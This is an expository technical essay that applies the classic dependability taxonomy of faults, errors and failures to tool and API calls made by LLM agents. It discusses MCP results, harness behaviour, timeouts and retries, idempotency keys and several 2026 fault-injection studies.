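# Classifying Tool and API Failures by Domain, Detectability and Consistency

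## Services, failures and tool calls

Dependable computing is the branch of computer engineering that studies how systems go wrong and when people can justifiably rely on them. Its standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A joint committee of two professional bodies began work on the terms in 1980, and the 2004 article replaced several earlier versions. Its definitions are meant to fit anything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with human operators.

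AI agents came two decades later. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and equips with tools, such as a web search, a database, a weather service, or any other software with an API (an interface that other programs can call). The agent acts on a tool's output, which may be wrong, late or missing, sometimes with a warning. The 2004 vocabulary has exact names for these cases and applies to tools with little change.

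### Systems, services and functions

Avižienis and colleagues define a *system* as anything that interacts with other things, such as programs, machines, people or the weather. A *user* is another system that receives something from it, so a user can be a program or a person. The *service* is the system's behavior as its users perceive it, and the *service interface* is the part of the system's boundary where they receive it. The part of the system's state that users can perceive at that interface is its external state. The rest is internal, and users cannot check it directly.

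A system's *function* is what people intend it to do, and its *functional specification* describes that function. Service is correct when it implements the function. A *service failure*, or simply a failure, is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.

### From fault to error to failure

A *fault* is the cause of a failure. It makes part of the system's state wrong, and that part is the *error*, which may lead to a failure later. A weather tool can show the difference. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface through which agents call tools. *Tools* (2026), the part of the protocol that specifies how a tool call works, includes a sample tool named `get_weather_data`, which takes a city name or zip code and returns the temperature in Celsius, the conditions and the humidity.

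Suppose the server for such a tool uses several data providers, one of which reports in Fahrenheit, and the programmer forgets to convert that provider's readings. The missing conversion is the fault. It lies dormant until the server first fetches a reading from that provider. The server then fetches 28 °F (about −2 °C) for Buffalo and stores the number 28 in a field meant for Celsius. That stored number is the error. If a reading from another provider overwrites it before anyone requests Buffalo's temperature, the error disappears and no failure occurs. If a request arrives first, the server returns 28 °C, the error reaches the service interface, and the server has failed.

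The chain then repeats in the agent that made the request, which is helping a road crew decide whether to salt a bridge. The server's failure is an external fault for the agent, and the 28 in the agent's context is now an error in its state. When the model writes that there is no risk of frost, the agent fails its user, the crew. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, call the links of the chain activation (fault to error), propagation (error to failure) and causation (failure to the next system's fault).

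What counts as the fault therefore depends on whose system is under discussion. The server's developer looks for a missing line of code, while the agent's developer can't see the code and has to cope with a bad reading. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) base an experiment on this point in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They leave the servers unchanged and put a program between agent and server that alters or withholds the replies, because a broken server and a tampered reply are the same external fault from the agent's side.

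### Function versus specification

A service can comply with its written specification and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe the function. Avižienis and colleagues therefore do not define a failure as a departure from the specification, although that would be simpler. In such cases the specification itself contains a fault, such as an omission, an unwarranted assumption or a typing mistake, which people may notice only from its consequences. Failures can thus be "subjective and disputable", and somebody has to judge them.

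The sample weather tool accepts a "city name or zip code". An agent working for a user in Illinois sends "Springfield" and gets the weather for Springfield, Missouri. The schema doesn't forbid that answer. The user has good reason to call it a failure, but the tool's developer can fairly reply that the agent could have sent a zip code. The specification can't resolve the disagreement because it doesn't define how the tool should handle an ambiguous name.

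This is normal for agent tools. Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes a formal description of a tool's output optional, and the current draft makes even the plain-language description optional. Even an output schema may not help much. The schema for `get_weather_data` requires the temperature to be a number, so it accepts 28. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,093 had no description of what their tools return and 3,449 gave wrong meanings for parameters. (Its experiments measured how such defects affect a model's choice of tool, not how well the model judges the results.) Failure is better judged by function than by departure from the documentation, because otherwise a tool whose documentation leaves out the return value could return almost anything without failing.

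Under the 2004 definition, someone has to decide what the function is. Iannillo and colleagues instead define a service failure as a deviation from what the client expects. The two definitions agree on the missing conversion but differ when the client expects the wrong thing. If an agent asks a current-conditions tool for tomorrow's forecast and mistakes today's weather for it, the client-based definition counts this as a failure even though the tool did its job.

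This leaves room for argument about borderline cases, but most cases seem clear enough. Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to sort 57,240 discussion threads from public MCP projects by type of failure, and two senior researchers independently labeled a sample of 117. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.93 for the type of failure. But these were mostly cases that somebody had already thought worth reporting, so the result is little evidence of agreement in cases where it is disputed whether a failure occurred at all.

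### Four viewpoints and the question of severity

Avižienis and colleagues describe any failure from four viewpoints:

- **Domain:** whether the content of the service was wrong, its timing, or both.
- **Detectability:** whether the system warned its user of the failure.
- **Consistency:** whether all users, where there are several, perceived the same incorrect service.
- **Consequences:** how much harm the failure did to the system's environment.

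The viewpoint of consequences gives each failure a *severity*, and only the two ends of that scale have fixed definitions. A failure is minor when the harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service. It is catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit, or when the two have no common measure. The number of levels in between, the meaning of each level, and its acceptable probability depend on the application. The criteria for severity also depend on what is at stake. They might be the length of an outage for availability, the danger to human life for safety, the kind of information leaked for confidentiality, and the amount of data corrupted and whether it can be restored for integrity.

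A failure's severity depends on what the application does with the result. When a server falsely reports a temperature of 28 °C, someone who asked what to wear has a cold walk, while a road crew leaves a bridge icy. Both received the same number, so inspecting the server's output can't reveal the severity. The operator of a public tool server usually doesn't know what its callers are doing, so whoever builds the agent has to rank the failures.

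Severity is also part of the definition of dependability. Under one of the two definitions in the 2004 article, a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", so a dependable system may still fail occasionally.

Engineers can also choose how a system fails. A *fail-controlled* system fails only in the ways that its dependability specification lists, and only to an acceptable extent. If all its failures are halts, it is a *fail-halt* (or *fail-stop*) system. A fail-halt system is *fail-passive* if its output freezes at a constant value and *fail-silent* if it produces no output. Recent work on agents often uses "silent" differently, to mean wrong output without a warning. In a *fail-safe* system, the failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor.

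A fail-silent service is not necessarily fail-safe. A weather server that sends nothing when it loses its data is fail-silent, but if the road crew's agent treats a missing reading as "no frost expected", the crew may leave an icy bridge untreated.

### What happens in a tool call

So far the weather server has delivered its number straight to the agent. In practice there is a program in between. A language model on its own only writes text, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains, so someone has to write the software that carries out what the text asks for and sends back the results. That software is the *harness*. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop for the company's Claude models, and with an MCP server it runs as follows:

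1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with a name and an input schema for each.
2. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, here `get_weather_data` and "Buffalo". It runs nothing itself.
3. The harness takes the arguments out of the model's reply and sends them to the server in a `tools/call` message.
4. The server runs its code, which may query yet another service, and returns a result. The result holds the content and can carry a flag, `isError`, that marks a failed execution.
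5. The harness places the result in the model's context, which is the text the model has before it when it writes its next step.

The loop repeats until the model stops calling tools. The model never receives a tool's code, only its schema and whatever the harness returns. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, so the application developer does not control that part of the loop.

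An observer can judge a failure at three boundaries along this path. The *server output* is what the server sends to the harness. The *harness output* is what the harness produces as the result of that call. *What the model reads* is the text in the context when the model writes its next step. The 2004 terms fit this arrangement well because they allow one system to be both a user and a provider. The harness is the server's user and the model's provider. The terms also separate the interface where a provider delivers from the interface where a user receives.

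The same event can fall into different classes at different boundaries, so a report that "the tool failed without a warning" is incomplete unless it specifies the boundary.

Large results are a common example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits the result of an MCP tool to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) by default. The harness saves a longer result to a file and puts a message with the file's path in the conversation. The server's output is correct and saved in full, but the model receives only the path until it opens the file. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, reports a more serious case involving compaction, which many harnesses use to save space by replacing old conversation with a summary. In 38 of 237 inspected runs that paired one DeepSeek model with the Nanobot harness, the model received a compaction notice instead of the tool's result the first time that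 result was due to appear. In one run, the agent kept rereading small pieces of source code and did not start writing its fix until its 46th request. Someone checking only the server's replies would have found nothing wrong. How common this is in other pairings of model and harness is unknown.

Warnings can also get lost between the server and the model. Model Context Protocol recommends that harnesses pass tool execution errors (the ones with the `isError` flag) on to the model, but only permits them to pass on protocol errors, which cover problems such as an unknown tool. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". Partly for this reason, a change to Model Context Protocol moved invalid arguments, such as a flight date in the past, from protocol errors to tool execution errors, so that the model can read the error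 and correct the date. The harness can also add a warning itself. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a connection to a weather service fails and the application writes the error result that the model will read.

The request can also go wrong on its way out. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, compared the actions in models' requests with the actions the harness carried out. One model's request was to scroll down by five wheel clicks, but its harness scrolled up by 600. All six repetitions of the scrolling test failed until the benchmark's developers corrected the harness, and all six passed afterward. The application on the screen had responded correctly to the input it received, so the scroll was a failure only in relation to the model's request.

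It is harder to establish how much the middle of the path affects an agent's results. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) describes six harness designs that turn the same history into different records. One compresses past failures once the agent has repaired them. Iannillo and colleagues tested three agent frameworks with the same mix of faults, all injected between server and agent. Scores fell by 4.26 points out of 10 with LangChain, by 0.93 points more than that with a plan-and-execute framework, and by 0.84 points more than LangChain with OpenAI's framework. The plan-and-execute runs met an average of 8.6 faults, against 2.3 for LangChain, which may account for their larger loss. The OpenAI runs met only 1.8, so the number of faults doesn't explain their extra loss, but the confidence interval for that loss includes zero.

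## Content failures and timing failures

The domain of a failure is the aspect of the service that went wrong, and Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two. In a *content failure*, the information at the service interface is wrong, like the reading of 28 °C for Buffalo when it was freezing. In a *timing failure*, the information arrives too early or too late, or is delivered for the wrong length of time, as when a correct frost warning reaches the road crew after the trucks have left.

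Content and timing can also both be wrong. If the output stops changing, the failure is a *halt*. Suppose a weather service writes its latest reading to a file that agents can open. If the program that updates the file crashes on Monday, the file shows Monday's temperature all week. *Silence* is a halt in which nothing arrives at all. Any other failure of both content and timing is *erratic*, as when a service that should send one alert when the road freezes sends contradictory alerts at random moments.

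### Values and arrival times

Let (*v*, *t*) be an output with value *v* and arrival time *t*. Let *V* be the set of correct values for the request, and *T* the set of acceptable arrival times. The output is correct if and only if *v* ∈ *V* and *t* ∈ *T*.

Suppose it is −2 °C in Buffalo, and the crew needs the temperature to within one degree and no later than ten seconds after the request. Then *V* runs from −3 to −1 °C and *T* from 0 to 10 seconds. A reply of 28 after two seconds is a content failure, a reply of −2 after forty seconds is a timing failure, and a reply of 28 after forty seconds is both.

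Silence is hard to classify this way because there is no pair to check. Setting *t* to infinity puts it outside any *T* with an upper limit, but *v* still doesn't exist. This may be why classifications differ. Avižienis and colleagues count silence as a failure of both content and timing. Iannillo and colleagues count it as a timing failure alone, as does *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017), which sorts bug reports by type of failure. The choice matters little unless someone compares failure counts from different studies.

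Both sets depend on the function, so a tool's schema can't supply them. The schema accepts any number as a temperature, and the crew's *T* ends when the trucks leave, which the server's developer can't know. *V* can also change with *t*, as the temperature does, which raises the separate question of whether an outdated value is a content failure or a timing failure.

### Finer lists

Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, a set of conference slides, subdivides both domains. In the time domain, a process can stop, omit outputs, or deliver them early or late. In the value domain, it can deliver a "non-code" value, which the receiver can recognize as invalid, or an arbitrary value, which may look perfectly normal. (Both lists also run from "none" at one end to arbitrary behavior at the other.) The kinds look like this in agent tools:

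| Domain | Kind | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Stopping | The weather server crashes and answers no further calls. |
| Time | Omission | One reply gets lost, and the next call works. |
| Time | Early | A booking tool reports success before the booking exists. |
| Time | Late | The frost warning arrives after the trucks have left. |
| Value | Recognizably invalid | The temperature field contains "N/A", or 900. |
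| Value | Plausible and wrong | The server returns 28 °C for Buffalo during a frost. |

*An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* makes the same distinction within the value domain, using the example of a function that looks up a city's ZIP code. It calls a malformed code "out of domain" and another city's code an "invalid value". The second label can mislead, because another city's code looks valid.

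Some receivers can recognize a wrong value more easily than others. A harness that checks only the type of the temperature field will accept 900, while one that also checks the range will reject it. Both will accept 28, although a model with a snow report in its context might flag it. Distinguishing stopping from omission likewise depends on how long someone watches, because either could cause a single missing reply.

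Early failures are less obvious than late ones. With tools, the typical case is that the server reports success before the write has taken effect. Suppose an agent asks a server to reserve a meeting room. The server queues the request, replies "booked", and enters the booking in its database four seconds later. The server should not reply until the booking exists, so its reply came four seconds early. If the agent checks the list of bookings in the meantime, it finds nothing and may book a second room.

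If the database then rejects the booking because somebody else has taken the room, "booked" never becomes true. This is a content failure, because the reply would have been wrong whenever it arrived. The agent can't tell the two cases apart when it reads the reply. If the tool's function is only to accept requests, a prompt reply of "queued" is not a failure.

A slow read path can give the agent the same impression even when no reply comes early. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) simulates a mail service in which a sent message appears in search results only after 120 seconds. The message goes out and the confirmation arrives on time, but an agent that searches for the message immediately finds nothing.

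### Slow or stopped

In Powell's list, early and late failures exist only in systems with known time bounds. By the definition of a timing failure, no reply is late if *T* has no upper limit. A caller without such bounds therefore cannot tell a slow tool from a stopped one.

Powell considers a process P that sends a request to a process Q and waits for the answer. If each message takes at most Δ to travel and Q reacts within σ, a correct exchange takes at most 2Δ + σ, since both the request and the answer have to travel. With a Δ of one second and a σ of ten seconds, P can detect a failure after twelve seconds without an answer. P can identify what failed only if one of the two bounds is guaranteed. For instance, if the network never takes longer than Δ, the failure must be in Q.

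Without one of these bounds, a caller that gets no answer can't tell whether the server is dead, the server is slow or the network is slow. Waiting longer doesn't resolve this, because the answer may always arrive a second after the caller gives up. Agents that call tools over the internet are usually in this position, and Li notes that few APIs document how long a request may stay in progress. Harnesses therefore use a timeout to decide when to stop waiting, but a caller whose request times out still knows very little about the state of the server.

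When Iannillo and colleagues simulated late replies, they set the delay to 30 seconds because the connection timed out after 60. With a delay longer than the timeout, the agent would have received no reply. Their two timing failures, a late reply and no reply, are therefore distinct only when the delay is shorter than the timeout configured in the client.

### Timeouts after the server has acted

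Mistaking a slow server for a stopped one does little harm when a tool only reads data, since the agent can just ask again. The mistake can be serious if the tool changes something. For example, a payment server may charge the customer and then lose the connection before its confirmation gets through. The agent receives the same timeout as it would if the request had never arrived, and if it simply retries, the customer pays twice.

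Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe this as a gap between the response channel (what comes back to the agent) and the effect channel (what changes in the world). They call a tool atomic if its response always reflects the change of state accurately. Besides the timeout after dispatch, they list three ways in which tools fall short of this:

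- **Delayed visibility:** the action succeeds, but a read soon afterward returns the old state.
- **Partial success:** only some of the intended changes take place. If the tool reports complete success, this is a content failure.
- **Stale conflict:** another process has changed a record since the agent last read it, so the action fails. A service that refuses to overwrite a newer record may well be doing its job, in which case this isn't a service failure in the 2004 sense.

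The experiment used an agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulator, on two office tasks with 25 runs per setting. One version was told to retry immediately after an error, and the other ran inside a wrapper that first checked whether the action had already taken effect. At the highest fault level, the first version repeated actions in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other, compared with 20% on both with the wrapper. The reduction was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of task and fault level. On the second task, recording an invoice, 96% of the runs without the wrapper still ended in the correct final state, so checking only that state would have missed most of the duplicates. Because the first version was following instructions to retry, these figures measure the effect of that policy, not how often a model would choose it.

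In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried did at least as well as one that checked and then retried (about 80% success and 20% duplicates, against 72% and 28%). Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their wrapper can't help when the check returns outdated information.

Li proves that this problem is general. A write that has timed out may never have run or may still be in progress, and every check gives the same result in both cases until the write lands and becomes visible. A policy that always finishes the job within ten minutes when the write never ran must resend the request within that time. If the original write is instead due to land after twenty minutes, the agent sees exactly the same results during the first ten, so it still resends the request and the write happens twice. The same can happen with any time limit if the delay is long enough. As in Powell's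 argument, the problem arises because there is no bound on delay.

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the client attaches to a request so that the server carries out requests with the same label at most once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified in two cases: it reuses a key from the original request that the server still honors, or the evidence shows that the original request has not taken effect and will not do so later. A plain "not found" isn't enough evidence, because it fits three situations: the request never ran, it is still running, or it has finished but the result isn't visible yet. Retrying without a key creates a duplicate in the last two situations, and giving up leaves the job undone in the first.

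Li measured how agents cope in 25,930 runs with nine recent models. The six strongest models repeated a write in only 0.5% of runs when it had finished before they checked, but in 56% when it was still in progress as the timeout arrived. Waiting alone did not help. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending such a write duplicated it. Nearly all had waited for the documented lag of the read path, but they counted it from the error message, and the write had not yet finished.

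Waiting longer before checking worked when the delay had a short upper limit. When writes landed after 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking completed the task without duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs. Idempotency keys worked better than waiting. When every write accepted a key, duplicates of in-progress writes fell from 61% to 9% across four models, and the remaining cases came from agents that had omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. Automatic retries in the client software cut the share of flawless runs from 72% to 50%, because they repeated the write before the model had seen an error.

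Li's services were simulated, and each task ended with a reminder to do everything exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates of in-progress writes rose from 58% to 71% among the six models that Li retested. Agents in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) also seem to have been less careful. On twelve tasks that changed some stored state, ambiguous replies lowered the share of runs that reached the goal from 39% to 23%. Such a reply occurred in 310 runs, and in only 60 of them did the agent call a designated checking tool before it repeated the operation. (This count goes by the tool's name, so it doesn't show whether the agent checked the right object.)

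An agent that uses keys must also keep track of which key belongs to which request. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a valid key and a clear description of the server's guarantee, and it reused the key in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", it reused the valid key in only 10 of 40. When the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", it reused the valid key in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes under any label.

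*OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, turns this reasoning into rules. After a timeout, an agent may wait briefly and then repeat a read-only query. Before resubmitting a request that could have changed the system, it should use the original request's identifier to check its status. It should not automatically retry after an explicit error about parameters or authorization.

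### MCP-Injector and the mix of reported failures

Iannillo and colleagues have published the most detailed count of each kind of failure in real MCP servers. They needed it so that the mix of failures produced by MCP-Injector, their program for altering or withholding replies, would resemble what developers report.

In September 2025 they collected up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each of 1,774 public repositories. They filtered these down to 57,240 threads, which a language model sorted by type of failure. The model also labeled each thread by *persistence*. A permanent failure recurs on every call until somebody fixes it, a transient one clears by itself, and an intermittent one comes and goes. The 2004 taxonomy applies such terms to faults, and persistence is not among its four viewpoints on failures. Human annotators agreed somewhat less on persistence (a kappa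 of 0.80) than on the type of failure.

Most of the threads, 42,411, did not describe a failure. The other 14,829 break down as follows:

| Failure mode | Filed under | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Persistence unclear | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit error | Content | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 552 | 10,393 |
| Incorrect output | Content | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 50 | 1,939 |
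| Silent drop | Timing | 963 | 167 | 4 | 83 | 1,217 |
| Invalid output | Content | 511 | 47 | 1 | 25 | 584 |
| Delayed response | Timing | 157 | 51 | 1 | 24 | 233 |
| Minor mistake | Content | 177 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 202 |
| Mode unclear | – | 0 | 28 | 0 | 233 | 261 |

"Incorrect output" has a valid structure but the wrong meaning, while "invalid output" violates the schema. Of the 13,824 threads with a clear mode and persistence, 91.3% concern permanent failures. Timing failures are intermittent more often than content failures are (16% against 7%). Many timing failures may occur only under heavy load, which would explain the difference. Avižienis and colleagues give heavy load as an example of a fault that is hard to reproduce.

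These are proportions of reported failures, so they are weak evidence of how often calls fail. The table includes a failure only if somebody noticed it, reported it and described it well enough to classify. People rarely report a timeout that disappears on the second attempt, or notice a temperature that is wrong but plausible. Iannillo and colleagues call their mix of failures a stress profile because persistent, reproducible failures are more likely to appear in issue trackers.

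A companion study from an overlapping team, *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in MCP Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026), selected its cases even more strictly. The team started from the same 1,774 repositories, kept the 473 with enough contributors, activity and users, and confirmed 833 faults by hand from closed threads. The 55 MCP server developers they then surveyed had encountered an average of 20 of the taxonomy's 27 subcategories. This is good evidence that these kinds of fault are widespread, but it doesn't give a failure rate either.

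MCP-Injector has one operator for each failure mode. For a minor mistake, it changes single characters in about 8% of the words of a reply. For incorrect output, it replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type, since replacing nearly all of them would usually break the format and produce invalid output instead. For invalid output, it converts the result to a type that the schema forbids. For an explicit error, it replaces the result with an MCP error message. A delayed response arrives 30 seconds late, and a silent drop leaves the call hanging. No operator produces an early reply, cuts a result short or leaves part of it out.

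The experiment combined 25 tasks, three agent frameworks, two models and three repetitions. Each combination ran under three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without MCP-Injector, with MCP-Injector passing everything through unchanged, and with MCP-Injector introducing faults. The models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI. Another language model graded the results.

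With faults, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most of the drop came from worse answers rather than unfinished runs, which counted as zero. Agents completed 88 to 97% of runs, depending on the framework and model, and on tasks they completed both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%, compared with 60% overall. The overall figure includes 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition that encountered no fault, often because the agent never called a tool. Without these runs, the drop is 67%. The grading was also lenient in places. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and received 9.8 for fulfilling the task but only 1.2 for its use of tools.

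The large drop is less surprising given how the faults worked. MCP-Injector drew a failure at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent one then affected every later call to any tool. Of the 1,905 failures it produced, only nine were transient or intermittent. The score of 3.23 therefore mostly reflects agents whose tools were all broken for the whole run, so neither retrying nor switching tools could help. It is almost no evidence about brief failures, and because it pools all six operators, it can't show whether content failures do more damage than timing failures.

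The agents did not seem to realize that the failures were permanent. In one framework, the model writes down its reasoning before each round of calls. The larger model never distinguished a permanent failure from a temporary one in the traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined from that framework. It typically guessed that it had used the wrong parameters and tried a variation, or moved on to a similar tool. Across all frameworks, 38 runs contained at least three consecutive calls to the same failing tool, and the longest series had twelve retries.

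The larger model did not keep a greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. However, the confidence interval allows a modest effect in either direction, and both models belong to one family and ran with a context of 16,000 tokens. This is weak evidence for the general claim in the paper's subtitle that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance".

### Are explicit errors content failures?

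Explicit errors make up 71% of the failure mix, so their classification matters. Iannillo and colleagues classify them as content failures, which is correct as far as the domain is concerned. The agent asked for a temperature, and "access denied" isn't one, so *v* lies outside *V* even if the message arrives promptly. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* provides a precedent, listing "error message" among its value failures alongside a malformed ZIP code and a ZIP code for the wrong city.

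However, the list of modes mixes two dimensions. "Incorrect output" and "delayed response" describe how the service deviated, while "explicit error" describes a warning, which belongs to detectability. Powell's slides mix them similarly by labeling non-code values "signaled", although a malformed number comes with no warning and somebody has to check for it.

An error message can therefore hide a timing failure. Suppose the weather server queries a data provider, gets no response for 20 seconds and returns an error. The provider failed by not responding, but the server's output is an error message, which counts as content. The same can happen when the server itself doesn't respond and the harness writes the error. A developer's bug report might quote only the message. So the ratio of content failures to timing failures depends heavily on how explicit errors are treated. It is about nine to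 one when they count as content failures, and two to one among the 3,983 threads that remain when they are excluded.

Some explicit errors are failures only by the client's expectations, because a tool that rejects an impossible date is doing what its developers intended.

None of this affects the fall in scores, since the agents received the same messages whatever the category was called. But the proportions of content and timing failures would be more informative if each report recorded the domain separately from whether there was a warning. "Access denied" would then be a content failure with a warning, and a reading of 28 °C for Buffalo in freezing weather would be a content failure without one. A late result that follows a notice that the server is running behind would be a timing failure with a warning, which none of the six modes covers.

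## Signaled and unsignaled failures

Avižienis and colleagues also classify failures by *detectability*, or whether the system warns its user. A system may check whether its service is correct. If these checks detect a loss of service and the system warns its user, the failure is *signaled*. All other failures are *unsignaled*, including those of a system with no checks.

The checks can also go wrong. They may raise a warning when nothing has failed, which is a *false alarm*, or raise none when something has, which is a missed failure. With the weather server, the four combinations look like this on a day when it is −2 °C in Buffalo:

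| | Warning | No warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Failure** | Signaled failure: "sensor offline" instead of a temperature | Unsignaled (missed) failure: 28 °C |
| **No failure** | False alarm: −2 °C, marked "suspect" | Correct service: −2 °C |

A false alarm may lead the agent to discard a good reading or repeat an action that has already succeeded. For the road crew, a false frost warning wastes some salt, but a missed frost leaves the bridge icy, so the crew should accept quite a few false alarms. Another application might tolerate a different number.

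A broken check can go unnoticed for a long time because its output looks the same as that of a working check that finds no problems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in production, describes 67 checks that ran empty code because the program that executed them looked for the code in the wrong field. All 67 passed for months. The mistake was discovered only when a new check passed a test that it should have failed. In the same system, a summary counted the checks that failed but not those that crashed, so it printed "all invariants hold" even when many checks had crashed.

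### Degraded service

Avižienis and colleagues call a failure partial when it takes away part of a service and leaves the rest. The system then runs in a *degraded mode*, such as slow, limited or emergency service, and signals that mode to its users. This signal is more useful than a plain error because users can keep using what still works. If the weather server's humidity sensor breaks, the road crew can still use the temperature readings.

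The error flag in Model Context Protocol, `isError`, is poorly suited to reporting partial failures because it is either true or false. The output schema can also make them hard to report. The schema for `get_weather_data` requires a humidity, and servers must comply with their own schemas, so one that couldn't get the humidity can't leave it out. It could set the error flag and put the temperature in the error text, since the protocol's TypeScript library doesn't validate error results against the schema. It could also make up a humidity, which would turn a harmless partial failure into an unsignaled one. A schema that allows a missing humidity, with a field for the reason, would avoid the problem.

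The search API of GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, signals degraded service. When a query exceeds GitHub's time limit, the API returns the matches it has found so far and sets a field named `incomplete_results` to true. GitHub's *Understanding search results and potential timeouts* (2014) announced this warning in April 2014. Before then, callers received the same partial lists without a warning. The change turned unsignaled failures into signaled ones, though the lists remained partial.

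A value of "true" in the field correctly indicates that the query stopped early, but it is sometimes a false alarm if the caller takes it to mean that matches are missing. As GitHub points out, a query may have found every match before it ran out of time.

An `incomplete_results` value of "false" does not guarantee that the results are complete either. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search*, a query covers at most 4,000 repositories (project folders) and returns at most 1,000 results. Code search also covers only files smaller than 384 KB on each repository's default branch. The documentation states these limits, but it connects `incomplete_results` only to the time limit. An agent that has not read the documentation could easily take "false" to mean that the list is complete.

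### Signaled, detectable and noticed

"Detectability" is a slightly misleading name, because the 2004 definition is based on whether the system warned its user, not whether anyone could have found the failure. With agents, it helps to distinguish between signaled, detectable and noticed failures. A failure is signaled if a warning comes with it, detectable if some check available to the user would reveal it, such as a comparison with a second source, and noticed if the agent treats it as a problem.

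Each can hold without the other two:

- **Signaled only.** The only thermometer at a remote station fails its self-test and reads −1 °C instead of −4 °C. The server adds a field that marks the reading as suspect, but the agent ignores it. Nothing else measures the temperature there, so the agent couldn't have checked.
- **Detectable only.** The server returns 28 °C for Buffalo without a warning, and the agent believes it. Another weather service would have given −2 °C.
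- **Noticed only.** The remote station reads −1 °C again, this time without a warning. The agent rejects the reading because it confuses the station with one that closed last year. It is right to distrust the number, but only by luck.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding a missing warning is up to the tool's developer, but a check in the harness can catch a detectable failure even if the developer does nothing. Neither fix will help much if the agent ignores a clear warning.

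Definitions in recent work often blur these properties. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific tools that agents can call through the ToolUniverse platform. They define a "silent failure" as a call that appears successful but returns incomplete or otherwise inadequate information without adequately disclosing the limitation. This definition describes a missing signal, but they explain the name by saying that the user or agent is unaware of the failure, which is about noticing. In one of their examples, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports "the records". If the reply included the total of 10,000, the failure was arguably signaled and the agent overlooked the signal. Otherwise, the failure was unsignaled.

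### Where a tool can put a warning

A tool can warn its caller in several places, and they differ in who gets to read the warning first:

| Place | Example | First reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol error | Code −32602, "Unknown tool" | The harness |
| HTTP status | 422, "Validation failed" | The program that called the web API |
| MCP error flag | `isError: true`, with the text "Invalid departure date" | The harness, which should pass it to the model |
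| Field in a successful reply | `incomplete_results: true` | Any program that parses the reply |
| Prose | "Showing the first 100 rows" | Usually the model |

An HTTP status is the number a web server returns to report how a request went, such as 200 for success or 503 for an unavailable service. Many MCP servers are wrappers around a web API. The wrapper receives the status, which reaches the model only if the wrapper translates it into one of the other forms. If the wrapper ignores an error status such as 422 and forwards the body of the reply as an ordinary result, the model can recognize the error only from the text of the body.

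Model Context Protocol's *CallToolResult*, a reference page for the protocol's PHP library, specifies that a missing `isError` flag counts as false, meaning that the call succeeded. In the TypeScript library, almost any exception that a tool throws becomes a result with `isError: true` and the exception's message as its text. More careful error handling can remove this automatic warning. If a tool catches its own exception and returns "could not load data" as normal text without setting the flag, the result is marked as successful.

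Owotogbe and colleagues include this kind of fault, in which "a success response is returned despite an underlying tool failure", in their taxonomy of MCP servers.

Another field, `resultType`, shows whether a call has ended, not whether it succeeded. In the July 2026 version of the specification, the examples of tool results set it to "complete" when the call has ended and "input_required" when the server needs more information first. The sample error for a departure date in the past is also marked "complete", and a result with half its data missing may be too.

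A model can read a warning written in prose, but a harness that counts errors will probably miss it. A warning that appears only in the tool's documentation doesn't accompany the failure, so it is hardly a signal in the 2004 sense. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measures unsignaled failures in 15 real APIs and names constraints that exist only in prose as one known cause.

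Documentation can also be wrong about which signals to expect. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested the APIs of several language model providers before an experiment, to find out whether each request setting worked. The tests took 270 calls. In four instances, the documented handling of a parameter or field contradicted what they measured:

- The documentation listed two settings as silently ignored (a random seed and a type of response format), but the API rejected them with HTTP errors.
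- The API silently ignored a documented hard limit on the length of a reply, and one reply exceeded it 39-fold.
- A field that should have contained a value came back as null.

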